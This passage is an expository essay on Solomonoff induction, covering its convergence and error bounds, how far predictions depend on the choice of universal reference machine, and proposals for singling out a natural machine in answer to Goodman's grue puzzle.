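Log loss is a way to score predictions. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, a quarter costs two, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. Over a whole record x, the predictor's successive probabilities multiply to M_U(x), so the losses add up to −log₂ M_U(x). Someone who knew the source would lose −log₂ μ(x). Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

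−log₂ M_U(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K_U(μ).

Not knowing the source therefore adds at most K_U(μ) bits to the total loss, however long the record is. If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the average extra loss over a million observations is at most 0.0001 bits per observation.

The inequality holds for every record, whether or not μ produced it, and μ can be any computable method of prediction. A Solomonoff predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, even if the world is not computable. The *Treatise* considers a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. No program can compute that chance exactly, but Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates it from the tosses so far, is a short program whose estimates approach it. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most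 the length of this program.

If μ did produce the data, we can also say how close the predicted probabilities come to the true ones. At step t, let u_t be the true probability that the next bit is 0, and m_t the predicted probability. On average, the predictor's extra log loss at this step is at least 2(u_t − m_t)² / ln 2 bits. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the predicted one 0.4, the average extra loss is 0.0294 bits and the formula guarantees 0.0289. Since the extra losses at all steps together cannot average more than K_U(μ), it follows that

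Σ E[(u_t − m_t)²] ≤ K_U(μ) · (ln 2)/2,

where E stands for the average over the records that the source might produce, and the sum runs over all steps for ever. This is Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978, in the form that *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives for bits. Chernov and his co-authors count the squared errors for both possible bits, so their limit is twice as high. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, this theorem is the main justification for using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity.

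For a source of 100 bits, the sum is at most about 35. A prediction that misses the true probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to it, so on average fewer than 3,500 predictions can be that far off, even if the sequence never ends. The predicted probabilities therefore converge to the true ones with probability one. But Chernov and colleagues mention that on some individual sequences that count as random for μ, the predictions keep oscillating around the true values. The theorem also does not identify the steps at which the errors occur, and Chernov and colleagues point out that the class of sources is too large to allow useful guarantees for particular steps.

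Convergence extends to predictions about the whole future. Suppose someone records the colours of ravens, and every raven is black. On any universal machine, the probability that all later ravens will be black then tends to one. Many ordinary priors lack this property. With a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens, the probability that the next raven is black after n black ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2), but the probability that all future ravens are black stays at zero. A universal prior avoids this problem because it gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, whichever universal machine is chosen.

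The result is simplest when the source always produces the same sequence. Then μ(x) = 1 for every beginning x of that sequence, and the total log loss is at most K_U(μ), which is now the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If the predictor always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, then each time it is wrong, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the length of the program in bits. On a machine that ran Python, a Solomonoff predictor would make at most about 2,000 mistakes on all the binary digits of π, whereas random guessing would produce about 500,000 mistakes in the first million digits.

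For bits, we cannot expect a much lower limit, since the predictor can learn at most one bit about the source at each step. For larger observations, the limit can be far too high. Chernov and his co-authors imagine a source that shows the same picture again and again. The picture has 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, so if it has no pattern, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits. The theorem would then allow millions of mistakes, although anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect to see it again. Chernov and his co-authors prove a tighter limit on future errors, which depends mainly on the complexity of the source given the observations so far. Once the picture has appeared, a program for the source only needs to copy it, so the limit drops to a constant, whose size again depends on the machine.

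### What a change of machine adds

Let V be another universal machine, and let c be the length of the compiler prefix that makes V behave like U. The argument used for the invariance theorem also shows that K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c. All three limits depend on the machine only through the complexity of the source, so each holds for V if we replace K_U(μ) with K_U(μ) + c.

| | Limit with U | Limit with V |
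|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss, in bits | K_U(μ) | K_U(μ) + c |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.35 · K_U(μ) | 0.35 · (K_U(μ) + c) |
| Mistakes on a computable sequence | K_U(μ) | K_U(μ) + c |

In the example of the grue machine, c was about 20 bits. If all emeralds are green forever, someone using U makes at most 30 mistakes and someone using V at most 50. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, according to a passage quoted by Bauwens and colleagues. A 300-bit prefix raises the limit on total mistakes over an endless sequence by 300 and the limit on the sum of squared errors by 104.

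Two people who start from different machines will also come to agree, because both their predictions approach the true probabilities. The *Treatise* therefore concludes that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Neth regards this convergence as the usual reply to the objection that the prior depends on the machine, but he argues that this reply cannot be used for computable approximations.

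What counts as short depends on c, which has no upper limit. Young notes that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. The argument works for any two machines, but it is reassuring only when the prefix that translates between them is short compared with the data.

### Two universal priors and two coins

The compiler prefixes in the two directions keep the ratio M_V(x) / M_U(x) between two positive constants that do not depend on the string x. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) consider this result surprisingly strong and contrast it with two coins that differ very slightly.

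A run of n heads has probability 2^-n with a fair coin and (1/2 + ε)^n with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. The second probability is larger by a factor of (1 + 2ε)^n. If ε is 0.01, this factor is about 400 million after 1,000 heads and about 10^86 after 10,000. With ordinary tosses of the biased coin, the factor grows more slowly, typically taking very roughly 100,000 tosses to reach several hundred million. However small ε is, the factor eventually exceeds any limit, so a statistician can tell the coins apart with enough tosses.

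The probabilities that two universal priors assign to the same data differ by at most a constant factor, however much data there is. If the compiler prefixes between U and V are 20 bits long, no record is more than about a million times as probable on one machine as on the other. By this standard, two universal priors are more alike than a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, because the ratio between the coins' probabilities can grow without limit as tosses accumulate.

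However, the limit applies to the record as a whole, so a single prediction can account for all the difference it allows. The users of U and of the grue machine V agree about every record of up to N emeralds, but after N green ones they make opposite predictions at odds of about a million to one. If the next emerald is green, the record of N + 1 emeralds is about a million times as probable on U as on V, which is about the largest ratio the inequalities allow. McQueen and Müller write that the difference between the priors becomes insignificant for longer and longer strings. The average difference per observation does become insignificant, but the difference on the next observation can still be large.

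### Counting only what holds for every machine

One can also accept that some answers depend on the machine but refuse to count them as results. Müller took this position in his earlier paper and now builds it into the definitions of his theory. *Realism about the external world* is an adversarial collaboration, which Müller and McQueen wrote together to clarify exactly where they disagree. McQueen, a realist, believes that there is fundamentally a physical world with observers in it. Müller defends algorithmic idealism, which takes the momentary states of observers as fundamental and treats the physical world as a regularity in how these states follow one another.

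In the simplest version of the theory, an observer's state is a finite string x, and the next state adds one bit to it. Each bit has the chance that Solomonoff induction gives it, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1. By definition, a statement counts as a claim of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine U. For instance, it is a claim of the theory that after a run of n ones, the chance of another approaches certainty as n grows. It is not a claim of the theory that this chance is above 99 per cent after a thousand ones, because the grue machine with N = 1,000 is a counterexample.

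Müller says the claims concern long strings in particular, but does not specify how long. He compares this to calculations in quantum field theory that work only when some quantity, such as the strength of an interaction, is small. Physicists have no exact definition of "small", but know how to use such calculations.

His main application is the problem of Boltzmann brains. In some models of the universe, random fluctuations occasionally assemble a brain with false memories, and over an endless future such brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones. This seems to imply that you are probably one of them and about to disintegrate. Müller replies that you should ask what you will experience next, which you can answer by induction without counting brains. Your present state compresses well together with an ordinary future but not with the future of a Boltzmann brain, which is noise, so the ordinary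 future is far more likely.

This conclusion probably does not satisfy Müller's own rule. Let N be the length of your present state x, and define a machine V that sets aside its first twenty input bits. If they are all zeros, V runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise, V runs U on the rest only until U has output N bits, then copies the remaining input to the output. V is universal, since twenty zeros make it behave like U, and it gives the same probability as U to every string of up to N bits. But only about one random input in a million begins with twenty zeros, so V predicts pure noise after x with a probability of about 999,999 in a million.

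The great length of x does not help. A program that makes U behave like V mainly has to contain the number N, and even if x has 10^15 bits, writing down N takes only 50. The order in which we choose the machine and the string matters here, as it did in the invariance theorem. If we fix V first and then consider ever longer records of an ordinary life, a few dozen bits of predictable experience after position N are enough for V to predict ordinary life as well. This long-run result holds for every machine, but machines can still give different predictions about what happens next to an observer whose state is x. The strict rule therefore makes the theory independent of the machine, but leaves it unable to predict any particular next observation.

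### Theorems that depend on the machine

McQueen and Müller describe the theorems of algorithmic information theory as always true regardless of the machine. This is nearly right, but Bauwens and colleagues have collected exceptions. They begin with theorems that remain true if one adds a bounded amount to every complexity. Write C(x) for the plain complexity of x. For strings of at most n bits, the complexity of a pair satisfies

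C(x, y) ≤ C(x) + C(y) + O(log n),

and a change of machine makes no difference, because the last term absorbs any constant. The uncomputability of complexity also belongs here, once we state it for every function within a constant of C, as the proof permits.

Some theorems are true on every machine even though shifting all complexities by a constant can make them false. For example, for every length n, some string of n bits has a complexity of at least n, because there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits. Subtracting a large enough constant from all complexities makes this statement false, but the resulting function is not the complexity function of any machine, so changing machines cannot make the theorem false.

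Whether complexities are even or odd depends on the machine. Putting 1 or 01 in front of each program of an optimal machine, whichever makes the length even, gives a new machine that runs only programs of even length. All its complexities are therefore even, and it is still optimal because each program grows by at most two bits. However, it is not universal in Solomonoff's sense, because a universal machine has to imitate machines that halt on every input, which it can do only if it also accepts programs of odd length.

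Bauwens and colleagues show how to make such a machine universal without changing any complexity. A string that begins with a long run of zeros can be described more briefly by stating the number of zeros. A shortest program never has a much shorter description, because that description would give a shorter way to produce the same output. So for some number d, no shortest program begins with d zeros. Bauwens and colleagues then redefine the machine on all programs that begin with d zeros, so that it runs a universal machine on what follows. If d is large enough, these new programs are too long to lower any complexity. Every string then has even complexity on the resulting universal machine, and a similar construction makes every complexity odd.

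An. Muchnik and S. Positselsky found a more serious example than parity, for prefix-free programs. It concerns the list of all true statements of the form "the complexity of x is less than n", and whether being able to look up any such statement is enough to solve the halting problem. If each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones, it is enough for every universal machine. Muchnik and Positselsky studied a stricter procedure, in which all the questions must be written down in advance, together with a table that gives the conclusion for each combination of answers. Under this restriction, the list is enough for some universal machines but not for others, and adjusting constants does not remove the difference.

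Optimal and universal machines do not differ if one looks only at complexities, but they can differ in probabilities. Bauwens and colleagues report J. Miller's example about the probability that a prefix-free machine prints exactly x and halts when its input is random. This probability always has random binary digits on a universal machine, but on a suitable optimal machine it is an exact power of two for every x. Young discusses a similar case for the priors used in prediction. An optimal machine can give 0 and 1 a probability of exactly one half each as the first output bit, so that it always prints something. A universal machine cannot, because it must be able to imitate a machine that never prints anything. This matters little for prediction, since optimality already guarantees dominance up to a constant factor, and the error bounds follow from that.

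Constants cause more trouble when mathematicians use complexity to prove theorems about other things, though sometimes they can eliminate the constants. For example, one inequality limits the number of points in a three-dimensional set by the sizes of its three two-dimensional projections. A proof based on complexity leaves an error term, but if we apply the argument to N copies of the set at once and let N grow, the error becomes negligible and we get the exact inequality.

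In other cases the constant is part of the answer. Suppose that for every n, at most 2^(0.99n) strings of length n are forbidden. Then some infinite sequence contains no forbidden string longer than some constant c. This statement does not mention machines or programs, but the proof that uses complexity, based on an idea of Levin's, shows only that c exists. Getting a number from this proof requires choosing a particular machine and working out every constant, and Bauwens and colleagues expect the resulting c to be huge. Other proofs avoid complexity altogether.

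## The view that some machines are privileged

If everyone agreed on one machine, the constants in these theorems would have definite values. Bauwens and colleagues add that "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective meaning, though still a somewhat arbitrary one. But people could also agree on the grue machine, so agreement alone does not answer Goodman. To answer him, we would need a natural machine, one we had a better reason than convenience to use as the reference.

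Hutter, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the formal identification of natural machines the most important problem on his list and probably also the hardest. He also suggests a more modest approach, which is to collect properties that a natural machine ought to have and prove that at least one machine has them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) denies that there is a canonical universal machine. The grue machine V is a good test for any proposal because it differs from the ordinary machine U by only about 20 bits but leads to the opposite prediction about emerald N + 1.

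### Why tens of bits matter

Kolmogorov expected the complexities measured on different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, but he was thinking of long texts such as *War and Peace*. The novel has about three million characters and compresses to several million bits, so a difference of a few hundred bits is negligible.

Levin thought that hundreds of bits were too many. In a 1977 paper that Bauwens and colleagues quote at length, he pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, and that in such cases an acceptable constant is at most some tens of bits. The universal prior is an example. If two machines disagree about the length of the shortest program for a string, their users disagree about its probability by roughly these factors:

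| Difference in bits | Factor in probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10^6 |
| 300 | 10^90 |
| 1,876 | 10^565 |
| 10,000 | 10^3010 |

The evidence from a thousand tails was another example, and the same reasoning applies to any suspicious event. If there are k equally unlikely events that would all have looked suspicious, and one of them happens, statisticians count this as k times weaker evidence than if someone had named the event in advance. There are about 2^C events of complexity C or less. Bauwens and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of an event A by 2^C(A), which gives an effective p-value of

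2^C(A) · Pr[A].

Suppose event A has complexity 100 and probability 2^-1000, and event B has complexity 1,000 and probability 2^-2000. The effective p-values are 2^-900 for A and 2^-1000 for B, so B is the stronger evidence. On a machine that makes A 60 bits simpler and B 60 bits more complex, the p-values are 2^-960 for A and 2^-940 for B, so A is the stronger evidence. If complexities can differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable machines, this comparison has no definite answer.

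Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of courts using a particular complexity function as a standard for statistical proof. They speculate that large language models could supply the probabilities, but then people would have to agree on a model and its training data.

### Concrete machines and their constants

Levin described a method for constructing concrete machines. He thought their complexities would probably differ from those of other natural machines by at most a few hundred bits, or several tens in one version, but he did not prove either figure. Ideally, he wanted a difference of only a few bits, but he thought this would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used his machine since.

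In a 1987 book, Chaitin defined complexity using a machine that runs a version of LISP, a programming language in which programs are nested lists. He wrote out several programs in full and used the machine to describe a particular random number with equations in whole numbers. He did not claim that his language was especially concise, and other researchers did not adopt his machine.

John Tromp chose combinatory logic, a minimal language whose programs consist only of a few basic functions applied to one another. Its universal program, which can run any other program, takes up only 425 bits. Because everything on this machine is explicit, Tromp could replace unspecified constants in theorems with numbers. For example, he proved that

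K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x\*) + 1876.

Here x\* is a shortest program for x, and K(y | x\*) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x\* as additional input. The inequality means that one can describe a pair by describing x and then using x\* to help describe y. Combining the two descriptions takes at most 1,876 extra bits. A better proof might lower this number, but it is currently more than 90 times as large as the difference between green and grue.

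For everyday programming languages, the constant is the length of an interpreter for one language written in another. Bauwens and colleagues note that home computers once had 32 kilobytes of memory and that an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. From this they estimate constants of 10^4 to 10^5 bits, though they call the comparison a rough analogy. Kolmogorov hoped to avoid constants this large, in the tens of thousands of bits. They would change the complexity of *War and Peace* by only a few per cent, but a bound with one in an exponent is useless.

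One might argue that Tromp's machine is privileged because it is so compact. But compactness does not distinguish U from V. Let u be a universal program for U, so that U(up) = U(p) for every program p. Then

V(up) = φ(U(up)) = φ(U(p)) = V(p),

where φ is the operation that flips all bits after position N. The same string u is therefore a universal program for V. If U is Tromp's machine, the grue machine built from it also has a universal program of 425 bits. One could even reduce the length to a single bit by adding a rule that the machine ignores a leading zero. To exclude V, a defender of a concrete machine would need a measure of compactness that also counts the instructions built into the machine, and this measure would have to be written in some language.

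### Machines made to order

Bauwens and colleagues also discuss the opposite method, which is to decide which constants should be small and then build a machine that makes them small. Suppose that a proof needs the complexity of A(x) to exceed that of x by very little, where A is some computable operation. Take a machine U and define a new machine U′ by

U′(1p) = U(p) and U′(0p) = A(U′(p)).

Programs for U work on U′ with an extra 1 in front, so switching from U to U′ raises no complexity by more than one bit. If p is a shortest program for x on U′, then 0p is a program for A(x), so the complexity of A(x) is at most one bit higher than that of x. Bauwens and colleagues use ten-bit codes instead of single bits to handle a hundred such operations at once, each with a constant of ten. They also include both directions of the formula for pairs, with constants of 20 and 30 plus logarithmic terms.

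*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly recommends that people agree on a machine for which all the special machines in the paper's proofs have short interpreters. After that, the exact choice matters little. Each person's existing knowledge enters the calculation separately.

Such machines are useful for proofs, but small constants do not make a machine natural. If we choose φ as the operation A, the shortest programs for the green and grue sequences on U′ differ in length by at most one bit, because φ is its own inverse. The same construction works for the universal prior, where the probabilities of x and φ(x) differ by at most a factor of two. After N green emeralds, a person who predicts with this machine gives the next one a chance of between one third and two thirds of being blue. The designer has to decide which operations should add only a few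 bits to a program, and would need a reason to exclude φ.

### Machines that imitate one another at random

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find the natural machines without first choosing a reference machine. His idea was that unnatural machines are generally hard for other machines to imitate. For example, the machine with the stored record of a million coin tosses needs only one bit to imitate U, but U needs about a million bits to imitate it.

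He turned this idea into a random walk on the universal machines. After a machine reads its first input bit, it treats the remaining input as some other machine would. For every universal machine, at least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, a coin toss decides which comes next, and if only one does, the walk goes there. The probability of moving from one machine to another therefore depends on how short the compiler prefixes are.

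If the walk settled down, each machine would have a fixed long-run share μ(U) of the visits, whatever the starting point. These shares would form a stationary distribution, meaning that another step of the walk would leave them unchanged. A machine that is hard to imitate would have a tiny share. One could then define the probability of a string s as an average over all universal machines,

P(s) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(s),

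where P_U(s) is the probability that U outputs s and halts when its input is random. Nobody would have had to choose a machine.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. He constructed an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M_i examines its next i input bits. If they are all zeros, it continues as an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise it continues as M_{i+1}. Each of these machines is universal, because the right number of zeros makes it behave like U. But the chance of getting those zeros is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, and it keeps halving. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a probability of

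(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

of moving along the series for ever. Once it has reached M₁₁, it has only about one chance in a thousand of ever falling back to U. Since the walk can get to M₁ from any universal machine, it eventually leaves every machine behind, and the long-run share of each is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

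Some smaller classes of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the class restarts as a fixed machine U whenever a certain string u appears in the input. Random input contains u repeatedly, so the walk keeps returning to U. However, the probabilities depend on which u and U are chosen.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof bears directly on grue. Let σ be a computable permutation of the strings, that is, a rule that gives every string a new name and uses each name exactly once. If we apply σ to the outputs of all machines, they still imitate one another with the same prefixes, so the random walk is the same. Therefore, if a class has a stationary distribution and contains the renamed version of each of its machines, a machine and its renamed version must have the same share, and s and σ(s) must have the same probability. The class of all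 universal machines contains every renamed version, and any string can be renamed as any other. If this class had a stationary distribution, infinitely many strings would need the same positive probability, which is impossible because probabilities add up to at most one.

The flip φ is a permutation of this kind, and the grue machine V is U with its outputs renamed by φ. In any class that is closed under φ and has a stationary distribution, U and V have the same probability. If a class contains U but not V, renaming the outputs of all its machines by φ produces a class that contains V but not U and has the same stationary probabilities. Müller's method does not determine which of the two classes is the natural one.

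He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His example is a box of gas whose exact state we want to describe by a string. One person might write the particles' positions before their velocities and another might do the reverse, and a computable permutation translates between the two formats. Any complexity measure for strings then assigns two complexities to the same state of the gas, depending on the format.

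This conclusion goes further than the proof. Renaming the outputs does not change how machines imitate one another, so the proof covers any criterion based only on imitation, but not one that depends on what the outputs mean or how people obtain them. To exclude the grue machine, a proposal therefore needs a fact that distinguishes a string x from φ(x) and a reason why that fact should count.

### Short compilers in both directions

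*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* regards a machine as natural if it has no extreme biases, and suggests testing this by whether the machine has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. The underlying assumption, which goes back to Hutter, is that for any two natural systems, a single short program on either one can interpret the other's programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers requiring short compilers in both directions.

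Each direction excludes a different kind of bad machine. The machine with the stored record of coin tosses fails because U needs about a million bits to imitate it. A second machine runs U only if its first thousand input bits are all zeros, and otherwise copies its input to the output. U can imitate this machine with a short prefix, since the rule is easy to write down. But the second machine needs a thousand zeros to imitate U, so it fails in the other direction.

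Leike and Hutter object that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference machine. The same prefix translates between U and the grue machine in either direction, so each does equally well when the other is the reference machine.

Even if everyone accepted U as the reference machine, someone would have to set a limit on the length of the interpreter. A limit of ten bits would exclude V, but it would probably also exclude nearly every language that anyone has proposed. A limit generous enough to admit two everyday programming languages with an interpreter of 10,000 bits between them would also admit grue machines with an enormous number of different switching points. A short interpreter rules out a built-in bias towards a very complex string, as the *Treatise* says, but not a bias towards the grue sequence, whose shortest program in our example has only 50 bits on U. A machine does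 not need a long interpreter to favour one 50-bit hypothesis over a 30-bit one.

### Averages over all universal machines

One might hope that the biases of individual machines cancel out in an average. There are infinitely many universal machines, so we cannot give them all the same weight. We can only choose positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to at most one, and that a program can approximate from below. The averaged prior is then

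P(x) = Σ w_i · M_{U_i}(x).

Young proves that the averages over all universal machines are exactly the universal priors of single machines, so this averaging produces no new priors. Every average is the prior of one machine because a machine can use its first input bits to pick a number i with probability w_i, and then run U_i on the rest of the input. This machine is universal, and its prior is the average.

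The other half of the theorem is more surprising, because it means that the prior of the grue machine is itself an average over all universal machines. Let P be any such average. V can imitate the machine that produces P, so a small share δ of V's prior consists of P:

M_V = (1 − δ) · M′ + δ · P.

M′ is what remains of V's prior after we remove this share and rescale the rest. If δ is small enough, M′ is also the prior of some universal machine V′. We can therefore write M_V as an average that gives V′ a weight of at least 1 − δ and every other universal machine a small positive weight. So M_V meets the demand that every universal machine contribute to the average, and it still predicts blue.

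The average depends on the weights given to the machines. If we average only U and V and give each a weight of one half, the average after N green emeralds favours green and blue equally, because M_V(x) = M_U(φ(x)). If we give simpler machines more weight, the average will tend to favour green when we measure simplicity on U and grue when we measure it on V. Young similarly concludes, about Hutter's open problem, that arbitrary weights cannot identify a class of universal machines that is especially good for induction, if one exists.

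Young's purpose is to let a predictor learn from many separate sequences, and the average has an advantage for this. After each sequence, the predictor multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to that sequence. Suppose a collector keeps separate records for emeralds, rubies and sapphires, with a 1 for each stone of the expected colour, and the grue machine V flips the bits after position N in every record. Once the emerald record passes position N without a change, V's weight falls by a factor of about a million relative to U's, so V also has less influence on the predictions about rubies. But until some record passes position N, U and V give every record the same probability, and the ratio of their weights does not change. V can be excluded before then only if the initial weights favour U.

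### Counting small Turing machines

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil proposed a method, described by Bauwens and colleagues, that produces numerical values for complexity. The method picks a Turing machine at random, with equal probability, from all those with a given alphabet and number of internal states, and runs it on an empty or random input. The frequency with which a string x appears as the output replaces the theoretical probability of x, and the negative logarithm of that frequency can serve as the complexity of x.

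Equal weights are possible here because each class is finite. A machine with two symbols and four states has a table with eight entries. Each entry specifies a symbol to write (two options), a direction to move (two options), and either the next state or a halt (five options). This makes 20 possibilities per entry and 20^8, or about 26 billion, possible tables. The number grows so quickly with the number of states that running every machine in a class is feasible only for very small machines, which leave only short strings on the tape when they halt.

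The method favours green only if we read every cell of the tape in the same way. On that reading, a machine generally needs extra states to count with if it is to print ones up to an arbitrary position and then switch to zeros, so such strings should be rarer than strings of ones only. If we instead flip the symbols in all cells after position N when we read the output, every table keeps its number of states, and the frequencies of x and φ(x) are swapped. Müller also writes that the output can be read from the tape in several inequivalent ways.

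The normal way of reading a tape is probably simpler, and most people would call this obvious, but the method was meant to explain such judgements, so it cannot assume them. Delahaye and Zenil's results would exclude the grue machine only if there were an independent reason to read all cells alike and to count the states of this particular kind of machine. Delahaye and Zenil would also need to show that their results for tiny machines carry over to larger ones.

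### What instruments can measure directly

Scorzato thinks that Kolmogorov complexity's dependence on the language rules out its use in the theory of knowledge. His alternative adds a fact about the world, namely which quantities we can measure directly. Müller's argument about renaming does not cover facts of this kind.

Scorzato's basic postulate is that a single direct measurement yields a central value and a convex region of uncertainty around it. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees", a result that can come only from combining several measurements or calculating from them.

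Suppose someone examines an emerald very close to Goodman's time t, using a colorimeter and a clock that each have a small uncertainty. The possible values of colour and time form one small box, but in terms of grue and bleen the box splits into two separate pieces, because a green stone is grue if examined just before t and bleen if examined just after. Grue can therefore be measured with a colorimeter and a clock, but it is not directly measurable in Scorzato's sense.

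Scorzato argues that an instrument that displays "grue" directly would be less accurate than a colorimeter, because its uncertainty would have to cover both pieces and the space between them. Any smaller stated uncertainty would overstate the instrument's precision. The only remaining possibility is that grue is a new physical quantity with new laws. But a theory of grue would still need the old quantities to describe all the objects that stay green, so it would have more basic quantities than the ordinary theory.

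He also has a more practical argument. Long after t, someone finds a drawer of green emeralds with no record of when people first examined them. We can see that they are green, but we cannot tell whether they are grue.

With this restriction, Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = min length[P(M′)],

where P(M′) is the list of assumptions in a formulation M′, and the minimum runs over all formulations, in any language, that are equivalent to M. Equivalent formulations must have the same logical content, and they must also make corresponding quantities measurable with the same precision. This is meant to exclude the trick of writing a whole theory as Ξ = 0, since in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision. A theory is out of the running if another theory is at least as simple and as accurate and is clearly better in one of these respects.

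He applies the rule to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could hide this assumption in the definition of a new word, "Ξ-people", which covers everyone except those alleged residents. But then researchers conducting a survey on any subject would have to ask participants whether they had lived in Bielefeld, and existing surveys don't contain this information.

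Scorzato wants to describe how scientists choose theories, and he does not claim that simple theories are more likely to be true. He says he knows of no case in which his rule contradicts a broad scientific consensus. This is his own assessment, but others can check it.

The proposal deals better with Goodman's words than with the grue machine. In the numbered-record version of the puzzle, the switch depends on the position N rather than on a clock. Nobody is uncertain whether an emerald is number 1,000,000 or number 1,000,001, so the region of uncertainty does not split. More importantly, the U user and the V user take the same spectrometer readings and differ only in the language they use to write the law connecting one reading with the next.

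Scorzato's definition allows any language, so it seems to allow one in which a rule for continuing a sequence contains a flip after N. He could reply that he counts the rules of logic among the assumptions, so the flip would add to the length. But the rules must also be written in some language, and V's user can choose one in which the ordinary rule needs the extra clause. To exclude V, Scorzato would have to extend his restriction from the quantities in a theory to the language of its laws.

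### The universe as the reference machine

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. A device that counts to a million before switching its output needs about 20 memory cells for the count. It should therefore be larger than a device that prints ones for ever, and renaming the outputs does not make it smaller.

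This criterion favours green if the devices keep working as they do now. If the laws of nature changed after the N-th output so that every printer swapped its two symbols, the small device would print the grue sequence and the device with the counter would print the green one. We have good reasons to think that this will not happen, but they are all inductions from how matter has behaved so far. A defender of the proposal would have to justify these inductions without assuming the physics that makes one device smaller than the other.

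The same paper reports that Solomonoff himself once found an objective universal device. He dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of algorithmic probability.

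## The view that the machine states prior assumptions

Solomonoff did not mind that a machine contains prior information, because a person who makes predictions has prior information too. On this view, choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior, and program lengths on that machine express assumptions the reasoner already had. Many philosophers think of all prior probabilities this way. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the position to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. They held that a rational person must have consistent probabilities and update them on new evidence by conditioning, but that rationality does not dictate the initial probabilities. Users of the ordinary machine U and the grue machine V then have different assumptions, and neither breaks a rule of probability.

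### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer to his own riddle fits this view well. In his terms, a predicate becomes entrenched when people repeatedly use it, or another word for the same things, to generalise from cases they have examined to cases they have not. If two hypotheses agree with all the evidence so far but contradict each other about new cases, and one uses much better entrenched predicates, Goodman drops the other. People have made many predictions about green things and hardly any about grue things, so he drops the grue hypothesis.

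Success alone would not favor "green" over "grue", since every green emerald examined before time t was also grue. Goodman therefore had to count how much each word had actually been used, which is a fact about the history of language rather than about emeralds. A community that had always spoken of "grue" would have an equally good record for that word.

For a reference machine, entrenchment would mean short codes for operations that people have often used before. A programmer could build such a machine from a library of commands and a record of how often people have used each one. An efficient code assigns about −log₂ f bits to a command that makes up a share f of all past uses, so a command used half the time gets one bit and a command used once in a million times gets about 20. If people have used "green" a million times as often as "grue", the green command is about 20 bits shorter,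 which is green's advantage on U in our example. New scientific concepts would start with long codes, which would get shorter as people used the concepts more.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a September 2026 paper by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, uses a counting argument to show that experience alone cannot tell us why habits that worked in the past should work in the future. An unknown rule assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each of the inputs 0 to 18, and we learn that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 rules that fit these observations, including the obvious one, that the output always equals the input. These rules are spread equally over the 19 possible outputs for the input 0, so someone who considers all rules equally likely has learned nothing about that input.

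Evolution has the same difficulty. In a hypothetical infinite population of creatures, every rule is equally common, and a creature survives the day only if its rule gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On the fourth day, with a new input, only one in 19 of them survives, the same share as on the first day.

The same counting argument applies to a series of whole problems. If every series is equally likely, the rules that solved the earlier problems give no information about the next one. A record of past use can therefore support entrenched words only for someone who already considers some continuations more likely than others.

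### Every list of weights has a machine

Program length might still seem to be a special source of prior probabilities, one that leaves less room for personal opinion than a free choice of numbers would. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that it leaves just as much room. They considered all sources ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including sources that may stop producing output. One can give each source a positive weight and take the weighted average

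ξ(x) = Σ w_i · ν_i(x),

which they call a universal mixture. The weights must add up to at most one, and a program must be able to approximate them from below too. Wood and colleagues showed that universal mixtures and universal machines produce exactly the same set of priors, not just priors that agree up to a constant factor.

The weights are easy to derive from a machine because its universal prior is already a mixture, in which a source with an L-bit compiler prefix has weight 2^-L.

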